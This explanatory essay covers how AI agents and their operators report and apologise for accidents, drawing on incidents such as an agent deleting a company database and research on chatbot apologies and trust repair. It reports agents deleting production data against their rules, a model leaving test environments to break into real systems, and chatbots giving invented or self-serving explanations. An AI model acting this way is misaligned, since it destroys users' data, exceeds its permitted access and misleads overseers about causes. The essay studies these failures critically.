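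In all three cases the owner recovered data from copies the agent hadn't destroyed, and the quality of the agent's report made little difference. If no copy exists, an honest report can't bring the data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that could not air after an agent reportedly wiped it from the production server. But a prompt report can give the owner time to recover a copy before it is gone. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, helps only customers who learn of a deletion within that time.

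### What a confession is worth

Crane presented the agent's answer as proof of what had gone wrong. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* questions why anyone would expect a chatbot that had just taken part in a major mistake to assign blame for it accurately.

The doubt is reasonable because the model composed its answer to Crane from the text available to it, which would have included its instructions, its earlier commands and his question. Anyone else with the same transcript could have written much the same confession. The account may be correct, but the model could have written it without any special access to what led it to issue the command.

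Chatbots also produce explanations and apologies to suit the complaint. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives several examples. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had lost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, although the conversation contained no earlier answer. A chatbot running Meta's Llama model gave copyright and neutrality as its reasons for not providing links. When the user objected, it withdrew both, gave a different reason and said it had no insight into the policy. Google's Gemini attributed its assumption that a surgeon was a man to "subconscious bias".

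Investigators should therefore break a confession into separate claims and check each one. The PocketOS confession contains at least four.

| What the agent claimed | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked it to delete anything | The user's instructions |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | The log of files and pages it opened |
| It broke its safety rules | The text of the rules |
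| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning it wrote before the command, and repeated runs of the same situation |

The first three are matters of record. The last is about motive, which is harder to settle.

The third claim doesn't quite fit the rule that the agent quoted, which forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent may still have broken the spirit of the rule, and Crane's project had other rules, but the quoted rule may never have clearly covered what the agent did. If so, rewriting it might help. A developer who took the confession at face value would instead ask why the agent ignored a clear prohibition, and rewriting the rule might do nothing to fix that.

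A dramatic confession can also draw attention away from everyone else. The agent's account of its own carelessness leaves out the token's excessive permissions and the missing confirmation step, problems that other customers might also have had. The July case is easier to trust because the agent's mistake is visible in the command itself. An agent can still suggest a cause, as long as it labels it as a guess.

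### What an incomplete report costs

In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, added to the trouble from an accident by omitting information about it. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, its usual response, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

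Cruise staff met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff already knew about the dragging. They tried to show the officials a video of it, but connection problems interfered in some meetings, and the staff did not point out the dragging. A written report to the federal road-safety regulator also omitted it. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive.

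Because of the collision, Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, and it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It paid about $2.1 million more solely because of how it reported the accident: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

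The largest loss is harder to divide between the accident and Cruise's account of it. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, but the department might have suspended the permits over the dragging even if Cruise had described it in full. General Motors also had commercial reasons to stop.

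The omission made the harm harder to repair because it cast doubt on Cruise's integrity. The dragging itself cast doubt on the company's ability, in Mayer and colleagues' sense of the word, and engineers could correct the software. A regulator who suspects that a company left out the worst part of one accident has less reason to believe its assurance that the fault is fixed, or its reports on other accidents.

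Handing over a record therefore doesn't, by itself, disclose what the record contains. An agent that attaches a 10,000-line log without mentioning that it deleted the backups repeats Cruise's mistake.

Sometimes the victim doesn't know an accident has happened. In 2026 Anthropic read its own transcripts and found that Claude had strayed out of test environments and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic then contacted them. The security company Sophos judged that this kind of self-audit earns trust, but thought Anthropic could have acted sooner.

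### Whether an agent can apologise

An apology is supposed to do more than inform the victim of what happened. In a 2008 book, the philosopher Nick Smith described the most serious kind, which he called a categorical apology. Magnus and colleagues list its twelve features, which the table applies to an agent, mostly following their reasoning.

| Feature of a categorical apology | Can an agent's message have it? |
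|---|---|
| It acknowledges the facts | Yes, if the log supports them |
| It accepts responsibility | In words only |
| It comes from the party responsible for the wrong | No |
| It names each harm instead of hiding one behind another | Yes |
| It identifies the moral principles that make the harm wrong | Perhaps |
| Both sides share those principles | Unclear |
| It recognises the victim as a moral agent | In words only |
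| It conveys unconditional regret | In words only |
| It reaches the victim | Yes |
| It commits the speaker to reform and redress | Only if someone can keep the promise |
| The speaker has sincere intentions | No |
| The speaker feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy | No |

Smith uses the list as a benchmark, so a message that falls short may still be a lesser kind of apology. Magnus and colleagues go further, arguing that chatbots cannot genuinely apologise and that their most elaborate attempts amount to the recorded "we apologise for the delay" on a bank's phone line.

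One argument that a chatbot cannot apologise is based on language. An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, and not just a statement of fact. It also requires first-person attitudes, and a chatbot's "I" comes from text in which other people used the word about themselves. Repeating their words does not give the chatbot their attitudes, just as someone who hears "I am angry" does not become angry by repeating it.

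Magnus and colleagues also make a moral argument. An offender who apologises asks the victim to accept that the offender is accountable and has had a change of heart. They hold that chatbots cannot make plans or sustain a relationship over time. Even if a chatbot does better after apologising, that doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to improve.

Pretending that a chatbot is sorry tells users only about an imaginary chatbot. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretence works better for statements of fact. People use "Orion's belt" to find stars without believing in a hunter in the sky, and they can likewise learn something about the world by treating a chatbot's output as testimony.

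Parts of this case are open to dispute. Magnus and colleagues cite philosophers who think language models probably have something a little like beliefs. Their remarks about chatbots that forget each conversation apply less to an agent that keeps notes between jobs, and they acknowledge that better versions remember more. But even an agent with beliefs and a good memory would have no money to pay for a lost database, and could not keep a promise if its operator replaced it.

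Magnus and colleagues' complaint about indiscriminate apology doesn't depend on a theory of mind. Apologising for every complaint is as uninformative as offering an excuse for every failure, and developers can test for the habit and train against it. Magnus and colleagues accept that a chatbot's apologies could be informative if it apologised more for more serious mistakes and didn't apologise when it had made none.

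### Whether a robot's apology hides the people responsible

Experiments suggest that robot apologies can restore some trust, even if the apologies are empty. In *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, Kureha (2023) asks whether, given this effect, people should make robots apologise.

He distinguishes apologies from excuses, justifications and denials of bad conduct. Someone who apologizes accepts that they did the act, that it was wrong and that they are responsible. Someone who makes an excuse denies being responsible, someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, and someone who issues a denial says they didn't do it. By these definitions, Cooper's remark about a "rogue customer AI" was closer to an excuse than to an apology, even though Railway also corrected its own system.

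Kureha objects to robot apologies because they put responsibility in the wrong place. Today's robots cannot bear responsibility, so an apology from one may obscure the people and companies who can. When users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting hate speech in 2016, Microsoft itself apologised and admitted that it had not tested the system well enough against such abuse, which an apology from Tay would not have revealed. Kureha also cites a concern that a child hurt by a care robot may trust the robot's promise to improve when nobody has improved it.

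Kureha has only indirect evidence that people blame a company less once its robot has apologised. He cites studies in which people assign robots some responsibility, though less than they assign to humans. He also describes Erica, an android whose designers had it apologise for mishearing so that it would seem to share the blame for a failed conversation. He presents the effect on blame for the company as plausible, not proven.

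Kureha would decide case by case whether a robot should apologise, considering how badly the people behind it behaved and how far the user is likely to blame the robot itself. Erica can apologise for mishearing someone, because the speaker only has to repeat a sentence and no developer has done anything seriously wrong. People also apologise for things that aren't their fault, and others rarely object. By the same reasoning, a scheduling agent can apologise for misreading a time. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, an apology from the agent alone would be a poor substitute for one from the companies involved.

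### Apologies as reports and commitments

Despite these objections, an agent can still provide much of what victims need from an apology. It can state the facts, the extent of the damage and the next steps, because these are all statements about the world, which Magnus and colleagues accept a chatbot can make. The July agent's message was valuable because it told the developer that his database was gone, whether or not the agent felt anything.

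An agent's message can also include a promise that someone else has to keep. A recorded apology on a bank's phone line is worth little, but if the bank used the recording to promise a call within the hour, customers would rightly hold the bank to it. An operator can likewise authorise its agent to say that a named employee is in charge, and that the company will restore the data by Friday and tell the customer when the fault is fixed.

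Kureha considers a weaker version of this, in which a robot sends its developers an error report whenever it apologises. He thinks this is not enough, because the user can't tell whether anyone acts on the report and nobody has accepted responsibility for what happens next. A named employee and a date partly answer that objection, provided the company intends to keep to them.

Companies have tried to deny responsibility for what their chatbots say. A tribunal in British Columbia decided one such case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and then applied, and Air Canada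 refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

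*Moffatt* was decided by a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a simple arrangement in which one company put a chatbot on its own website. At PocketOS, one company's model ran in a second company's tool and used a third company's token system to delete a fourth company's data. PocketOS's customers could cite *Moffatt* to argue that PocketOS is bound by what its software tells them, but the decision doesn't settle how the four companies should share the loss. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to live systems, also leaves open who is responsible for harm further down the line.

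Some operators who must answer for what their agents say will be tempted to keep the agents silent, for fear that an admission will be used in court. Hospitals have faced the same fear, and some have tested it with programmes that disclose errors to patients. An operator can reduce the risk by letting an agent report facts freely but requiring approval before it promises money or assigns legal fault. The operator should not let the agent deny a fault that the log confirms.

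### Who should do what

The agent should stop, save the record, report the accident promptly and help with the recovery. If the log shows that it made a mistake, it can say so and apologize for the trouble. It should also say which person or company will deal with the consequences, because the victim can't hold the agent accountable.

The operator should apologise to its customers and compensate them for their losses, even if it plans to recover the money from a supplier later. It chose to use the agent and decided what the agent could access, while its customers may not have known that an agent was involved. Crane was such an operator, listed in the AI Incident Database as a deployer of the agent, but the accident harmed him too. He was entitled to an explanation from Railway and Cursor, and he also owed one to the rental firms.

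Large organisations may have to settle who "the operator" is before anything goes wrong. In Aquino's article, James Cook of IBM gives the example of an agent that explains parental-leave policy, calculates whether an employee qualifies and then files the request. If it makes a mistake, the fault could lie with human resources, the technology department, compliance or whoever owns the process, and the employee should not have to find out which. A senior person can also answer for the mistake. Fortune reported that when Cursor's support bot invented a login policy and customers began to cancel, cofounder Michael Truell publicly acknowledged the wrong answer.

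The developer should investigate faults that could recur elsewhere. It can compare logs from many customers, run the model again in the same situation and correct every copy. It should warn other operators before they run into the fault, and apologise for its own share, such as a safeguard it advertised that didn't work. Hosting companies have a similar duty for the systems that agents act on. Railway's delayed deletion now protects customers other than PocketOS.

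This arrangement works less well for people who use an agent on their own. Baude was both the operator and the victim, so there was no intermediary company to apologise or pay. Only the developer could find out whether the same fault threatened other people's files. Developers could give such users a simple way to submit the log after an accident, and write back when they find the cause.

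## Wording the apology: what experiments with people show

Once the facts of an accident are known, the agent or its operator has to tell the victim what happened. They can do this before or after the victim notices the harm, and can accept the blame or place it elsewhere. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six parts that an apology may contain: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise not to repeat the harm and a request for forgiveness. Experimenters usually vary one or two of these and hold the rest fixed. They mostly set aside whether a machine can really apologise, and study how people respond to words that would count as an apology from a person.

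### Apology and denial between people

The human baseline comes from *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), in which 200 students imagined that they were hiring a tax accountant. They watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant because her last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and the other half heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

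The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Her response | Her integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Apologising worked better than denial when the applicant was accused of ignorance, but worse when she was accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a single act. People take one good performance on a difficult job as proof of ability, but may put a poor one down to a bad day. They take a single act of cheating as proof of dishonesty, because they assume that honest people never cheat, whereas good behaviour proves little, since a dishonest person may behave well for years. An applicant who admits ignorance therefore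 loses little trust and can believably promise to do better, but no promise makes up for admitting fraud.

Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated their likelihood of hiring her at about 5 before the accusation. The rating fell to 3.3 after she was accused of ignorance and to 2.0 after she was accused of dishonesty.

A denial may also turn out to be false. Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 444 students watched the interview and then also read a ruling from the state accountancy board. The next table shows how likely the students were to hire her after reading it.

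| Accusation | Board's ruling | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Didn't know the rules | Innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose | Guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Did it on purpose | Innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Kim and colleagues worry that people punish false denials of dishonesty too lightly. On most measures, the applicant who had falsely denied being dishonest did roughly as well as the one who had confessed, and her integrity score was slightly higher (2.72 compared with 2.63). However, her hiring score was more than a point lower. For an AI agent whose log may expose a false denial at any time, the hiring score is probably the better guide, since it comes closest to measuring whether anyone would use the agent again.

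An innocent applicant who apologised for dishonesty also lost more than a point. An agent that confesses to whatever a user alleges may therefore lose trust needlessly.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* treats errors by AI systems as typically failures of competence, for which experiments with people favour an apology. But an agent that ignored an explicit instruction may seem to lack integrity, and so may a company that left the worst part out of its report, as Cruise did. Denial seems a poor choice for a machine even in these cases. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study with robots, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, after failures of both competence and integrity.

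### Whether to speak, and how soon

Saying something usually beats saying nothing. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, had 357 people use a customer-service chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood the customer or failed to make any sense of the request, and Konopka and Wiesche compared four ways of repairing the error with no repair at all. An illustration in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* shows what the four look like:

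- an apology, such as "I apologize for my mistake. You're right."
- a question asking the user to point out the error
- a "local explanation", which attaches numbers to words in the request, such as +0.78 for "jeans" and −0.13 for "cap", apparently to show how much each one counted
- "counterfactual options", which are buttons for choosing an alternative

The apology, the explanation and the options all raised trust compared with no repair, but asking a question did not. Konopka and Wiesche conclude that repairs work better when the chatbot makes them alone than when the user has to help. This may be because customers who have just been misunderstood don't want to help find out why.

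In *Oops, I Did It Again*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people work on a physical task with a robot that sometimes failed. People rated the robot higher when it showed full or partial awareness of the failure than when it showed none, particularly after errors in grasping or planning.

But a bare "sorry" may achieve very little. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the vendor OwnYourAI's summary of an article by Turel and Cui (2026), describes two experiments in which people made estimates with advice from an AI or a human expert. Some tasks were objective, such as estimating a weight, and others were subjective, such as scoring attractiveness. The adviser was accurate at first, made a large error, and then either said nothing or apologised in one of several ways.

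Turel and Cui measured reliance by how far people moved from their own first guess toward the adviser's. If your first guess is 60 kg, the adviser says 80 kg and you settle on 75 kg, you have moved 15 of the 20 kg, so your reliance is 0.75. A simple apology from the AI restored neither reliance nor people's confidence in the advice. When the adviser erred and apologised, reliance fell on average by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. With a drop of 0.45, the person in the example would answer 66 kg instead of 75 kg.

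Konopka and Wiesche's apology may have done better because "You're right" at least shows the customer that the chatbot has accepted the correction. A general apology for an imperfect estimate doesn't show whether the next estimate will be better.

The evidence on timing is thinner. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model chat assistant. Trust was significantly higher when the assistant communicated its mistakes than when it didn't try to repair trust, and early repair tended to work better than late repair. There's also a practical reason to report a mistake early, since later steps build on it, whether it's a wrong step in assembly or a wrong figure an agent has put into a spreadsheet.

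Many experiments can't show how much it helps to own up unprompted, because the agent apologizes after the person has seen the error. We can reasonably expect people to give more credit to an agent that tells its user about a deleted folder before anyone notices it is missing, but testing this would require comparing the same apology before and after discovery.

### Whom or what to blame

In an apology with an internal attribution, the agent blames itself for the failure, while in one with an external attribution it blames outside causes. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) notes from earlier work that, between people, accepting the blame for a failure of competence restores more trust than shifting it. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* reports a similar result for AI agents. In its online experiment with 37 people, agents that openly took the blame and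 apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others.

Turel and Cui found the opposite. In the objective task, an AI that blamed an outside cause regained more reliance than one that blamed itself, and more reliance and confidence than a human expert who used the same kind of excuse. In the subjective task, blaming either cause made no difference to reliance. OwnYourAI suggests that users think of an AI's competence as fixed. If so, they may expect a person who admits to a gap in their knowledge to fill it soon, but would presumably not expect this of a program.

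Chen and colleagues asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about how much fish oil to take. The AI doctor gave advice that conflicted with what the participants already knew, then either blamed itself for retrieving inaccurate information or blamed the user for providing too little. Half the participants saw a human-like doctor on the screen, and half saw an ordinary chat window. The table gives trust after the explanation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

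| | Blames itself | Blames the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| Human-like doctor | 4.01 | 4.06 |

Taking the blame was slightly better on average, but the choice of whom to blame explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. Nearly all of this effect came from the ordinary chat window rather than the human-like doctor.

These experiments disagree partly because the researchers counted different things as an outside cause. Turel and Cui's AI said the information fed into it had not included similar images. Chen and colleagues counted a similar problem, inaccurate information, as the AI's own fault. In their external excuse, the AI blamed the person who was about to rate it. People could easily accept an excuse about missing information but resent being blamed themselves.

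Turel and Cui's two wordings are also more similar than their labels suggest. The self-blaming version said that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. Both versions told the user that the AI has trouble with images of this kind, which is useful to know regardless of who is to blame. The experiment is good evidence that how an AI words the cause of an error affects how much people rely on it, but weaker evidence that an AI should avoid taking responsibility.

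### Whether to explain

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Participants read three conversations between the chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong. In another, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and it suggested nursing or teaching. In the third, it cited a research paper that didn't exist. Each time, Alice pointed out the problem, and participants picked one of two apologies. The same successful correction followed both, so only the apology differed.

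A rote apology was only "I'm sorry." An explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected Alice.

| Mistake | Explanatory apology | Empathic apology | Which did people prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | It had not accounted for the time zone | The mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
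| Stereotyped career advice | Its assumption matched biases in its training data | Biased advice can unfairly limit people's choices | Empathic; no clear difference between the other two |
| Invented reference | It writes from patterns in its data without checking | Bad references waste time and cause frustration | No clear preference |

Across all three mistakes, people preferred the explanatory apology, followed by the empathic one and then the rote one. About half of those who chose an explanation said they valued being told the cause. Those who rejected one complained most often about unnecessary information (19%) or about excuses and shifted blame (12%). In the career advice case, some thought the chatbot was using its training data to justify a sexist answer.

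The quality of the explanations may account for some of these differences. The time-zone explanation identifies one mistake that Alice can check for next time. The explanation for the invented reference is true of everything the chatbot writes, so it doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

Choosing the nicer of two messages also doesn't show that someone trusts the chatbot again. Konopka and Wiesche came closer to measuring this in a later article, based on an experiment with 261 participants. According to TU Dortmund's summary, human-like repairs (an apology or a question) and system-like ones (an explanation or a set of options) restored stated trust to a similar degree, but people who received the system-like explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference. Other researchers need to replicate the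 result, since the same pair also ran the experiment with 357 people.

Using an agent more is not always an improvement. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* notes that explanations can increase misplaced confidence, and recommends that they clarify a system's limits instead of offering general acknowledgements. A sentence such as "I often misread handwritten totals, so please check those" might lead people to use an agent less for handwritten bills and more for printed ones, and both changes would serve their needs if the sentence is accurate.

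### Whether to express regret

In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, people who chose an empathic apology most often said that it acknowledged the effect of the error (26%) or was sincere and warm (25%). Those who rejected one mainly thought it contained unnecessary information. A few found it patronising, grovelling or too human (fewer than 4% for each complaint).

People preferred different kinds of apology, and an agent could not easily guess which kind a person would prefer. People who enjoy chatting with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who don't tended to prefer rote ones. People who like to understand and control the software tended to prefer explanations. Less predictably, people who thought chatbots had little capacity to think, feel or plan were more likely to prefer the empathic version. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that empathic wording may make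 up for the capacities these users think chatbots lack.

Chen and colleagues compared informative and warm messages from an AI doctor. Some participants saw the doctor give detailed advice on doses, with links. Others saw it address the user as "dear friend" and promise, "I'll always be here with you, supporting and protecting your health". Warmth raised trust from 3.81 to 4.26 when the doctor looked human, but made no difference in an ordinary chat window (3.73 and 3.72).

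That gain is hard to welcome because the AI doctor had just given doubtful medical advice, and a promise of constant protection doesn't make its next answer any safer. The overall recovery was also modest. Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the failure and rose to 3.88 after the repair, so people regained about a third of the trust they had lost. Every participant saw some form of repair, so we can't tell how much trust would have returned without one.

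Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found robots that apologised more likeable, while those that also offered a plan to fix the error seemed more capable. Someone deciding whether to give an agent another task needs to know how capable it is. One short expression of regret for the actual damage is probably enough to avoid seeming indifferent, and the rest of the message can explain the cause and the plan.

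### Why the results conflict

An agent's appearance affects how people take its words, but the findings conflict on how. *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (University of Michigan, 2021) reported that the success of apologies, denials, explanations and promises often depended on how human the robot looked. In an earlier experiment by Kim and Song, 193 people took an AI's advice in a stock-market game. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, human-like agents in that experiment restored more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did so by blaming something else. Chen and colleagues' results conflict with this, because their ordinary chat window did much better when it took the blame.

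Part of the explanation may be that the external excuse in Chen and colleagues' experiment blamed the user. People also rated the human-likeness of their human-like doctor at only 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 for the chat window. A designer can't safely conclude from either experiment that an agent with a friendly face needs a different kind of apology from a plain chat window.

The size and kind of the error also matter. Two experiments in *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) generally support the idea that minor errors seem normal in a human-like agent, because "to err is human", so users are less inclined to look for a cause. An elaborate explanation of a small slip could then draw attention to something they would have let pass. In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, people more readily expected a correct answer next time after the wrong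 reservation time than after the stereotyped career advice or the invented reference. Some did not think the career advice needed an apology.

People's feelings, stated trust and behaviour can also change independently. In an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether mild or severe (*Why human mistakes hurt more?*). Turel and Cui's participants, however, reduced their reliance on the AI more than on the human expert. Both findings can be true, because people may be less upset with a machine and still quicker to stop using it. A user's calm reply to an apology is therefore weak evidence that the user will give the agent the next job.

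The losses in most of these experiments were small or imaginary. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study imagined a consultation about fish oil, and those in Ashktorab and colleagues' study judged a mistake that affected a fictional Alice, who was always satisfied in the end. Jer Crane, by contrast, lost his customers' bookings on a working weekend. Someone in his position may care much more about whether the data still exists than about the difference between "sorry" and "so sorry". The experiments are most useful for errors of about the size they tested, such as a wrong booking or a bad estimate.

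### Excuses that work without being true

If blaming the input restores more reliance than admitting a limitation, as Turel and Cui's result suggests, a company can keep more customers by having its agent blame the input even when the software was at fault. OwnYourAI recommends that machine-like AI attribute errors in objective tasks to external causes, and that companies test different apologies on real users to see which restore the most reliance and confidence. It also suggests having an ethics board review the wording. Without that review, a company could adopt a false excuse even though nobody had decided to lie, because it would be selecting whichever wording kept people using the product.

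Something similar could happen with Chen and colleagues' AI doctor. The most trusted of the eight versions they tested (4.38) had a human-like appearance, offered warm emotional support and blamed the patient for giving too little information. Chen and colleagues recommend emotional support for failures that really do have an outside cause, but software that has learned only which message wins trust would use the same message for other failures too.

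A false explanation does harm when people rely on it. If an agent misreads invoices because of a software fault but tells the office that the scans were blurred, the office may buy a better scanner and get the same errors. A patient who wrongly believes she left something out may doubt herself next time, when she should doubt the answer.

OwnYourAI raises the possibility that a deceitful apology might be acceptable when it serves the user, for example if a navigation aid has to keep someone calm in a dangerous situation. An emergency may well justify a short message, but the message doesn't have to be false. The aid can say "Turn around at the next exit" and explain the cause later. Once the danger has passed, the driver needs to know the real cause to decide whether to use the aid again.

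In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, people became much less willing to hire an applicant whose denial proved false. But this penalty depends on someone finding out, and most users never see an agent's log. The operator therefore has to require the agent to give only causes that the log or an investigation supports, and to say so when it doesn't know the cause.

This rule allows the agent to cite an outside cause when that explanation is true. If a bank's system rejected a correct payment order, the agent should say so, because a false confession would also send the user looking for the fault in the wrong place. When an outside event and the agent's mistake both contributed, the apology should mention both.

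### Two apologies for the same mistake

Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent pays a flour mill's invoice for $2,400. A week later the mill resends the invoice by mistake, and the agent pays it again because it doesn't check the invoice number against its record of earlier payments.

Here is a poor apology, which the agent sends after the owner has found the second payment on her bank statement and complained:

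> I'm so, so sorry! I know how devastating this must be for you. Your supplier sent a duplicate invoice, which resulted in a duplicate payment. I have learned from this and it will never happen again. Could you please check whether I have made any other errors?

| Choice | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Waits for the complaint | Early repair tended to work better in Klein and colleagues' LEGO experiment. |
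| Tells the owner how she feels | A few of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants found such language patronising or grovelling. The message also never says how much money is missing. |
| Blames only the supplier | Turel and Cui's results suggest that this could restore some reliance. But it hides the missing check, so the owner can't protect herself against the next duplicate. |
| Promises that it will never happen again | Kim and colleagues' applicant made a similar promise when she apologised, so it may help at first. Here nobody has changed the agent, and the next duplicate will break the promise. |
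| Asks the owner to look for errors | Asking the user questions did not raise trust in Konopka and Wiesche's experiment. |

A sound apology goes out within minutes of the second payment:

> I paid invoice 1182 from the flour mill twice, on 3 March and again today at 9:14, so your account is $2,400 lower than it should be. I'm sorry. The mill sent the invoice a second time, and I paid it without checking the number against earlier payments. I have compared this year's other payments and found no duplicates. The remaining supplier payments are on hold. May I ask the mill for a refund? Dana Ortiz, who runs this service, will tell you by Friday what she has changed.

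| Choice | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Gives the amount, then says sorry once | People who liked empathic apologies most often valued the acknowledgement of the error's effect, according to Ashktorab and colleagues. |
| Admits the missing check | Between people, an apology worked better than a denial for a failure of competence, as Kim and colleagues found. |
| Mentions the mill's mistake too | It is true, and the owner may want to tell the mill. Coming with the agent's own mistake, it is less likely to look like an excuse. |
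| Checks the other payments itself | Repairs that the chatbot carried out itself did better than those that needed the user's help, as Konopka and Wiesche found. |
| Names a person and a date | The owner knows who will answer for the loss. |

These parts come from separate experiments and might work differently together. The sound version is fairly long, which is appropriate for a missing $2,400 but too much for a typing error. In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the people who chose the bare "I'm sorry" liked it for being short and direct. If the agent misspells the mill's name in a draft email, "Sorry, I've corrected the name" is probably enough.

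## Compensation and other apologies that cost something

A well-worded apology is free, so a party that intends to do the same harm again can offer one too. But if an apology is expensive enough, it may be worth making only for someone who means to behave well afterward. Game theorists call this a costly signal. Compensation also makes up some of the victim's loss, but that is a separate effect. An offender who burned the same amount of money in front of the victim would send the same signal without repairing anything.

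### When a price separates sincere from insincere apologies

Suppose a player has just defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the victim will defect from now on unless the player pays for an apology. After each round, the chance of another is 7/8, so the game will last seven more rounds on average. The value of forgiveness to the player depends on how they plan to act afterwards.

- A sincere player will cooperate from now on, earning 3 points a round instead of 1. Over seven rounds, forgiveness is worth 14 points.
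- An insincere player will defect again in the next round, earning 5 points instead of 1. That round happens with probability 7/8, so forgiveness is worth 3.5 points. After that, the player would have to pay again.

At any price between 3.5 and 14 points, only one of the two would pay for the apology, so the victim can tell them apart. At a price of 2 both would pay, so the victim would learn nothing from the apology, and at 15 neither would. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) gives the example of two people who have each stolen a cupcake. One wants a long, friendly relationship with the baker and has a lot to gain from an expensive apology. The other will steal again tomorrow and would then have to pay for another apology.

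The range of prices that distinguish sincere players from insincere ones shrinks as the relationship gets shorter. With a 3/4 chance of another round, forgiveness is worth 6 points to the sincere player and 3 to the insincere one. With a 1/2 chance, it is worth 2 points to both, so no price distinguishes them. A costly apology after a one-off sale is therefore poor evidence of good intentions, although the victim may still value the money.

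### Ho's model of apologies

*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) develops a general theory of apology as a signal. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies that theory to a firm and a customer.

1. The customer starts with a belief about how likely the firm is to be a good one.
2. The customer gets poor service, but can't tell whether to blame the firm or something outside its control, such as traffic.
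3. The firm decides whether to apologise, at a price.
4. The customer revises the belief, learns how good the alternative is, and stays or leaves.

The firm apologises if it expects the apology to add more profit than it costs. For example, if a returning customer is worth $60 and an apology raises the chance of keeping her from 70% to 80%, the apology is worth $6, so the firm would send a $5 coupon but not a $10 one.

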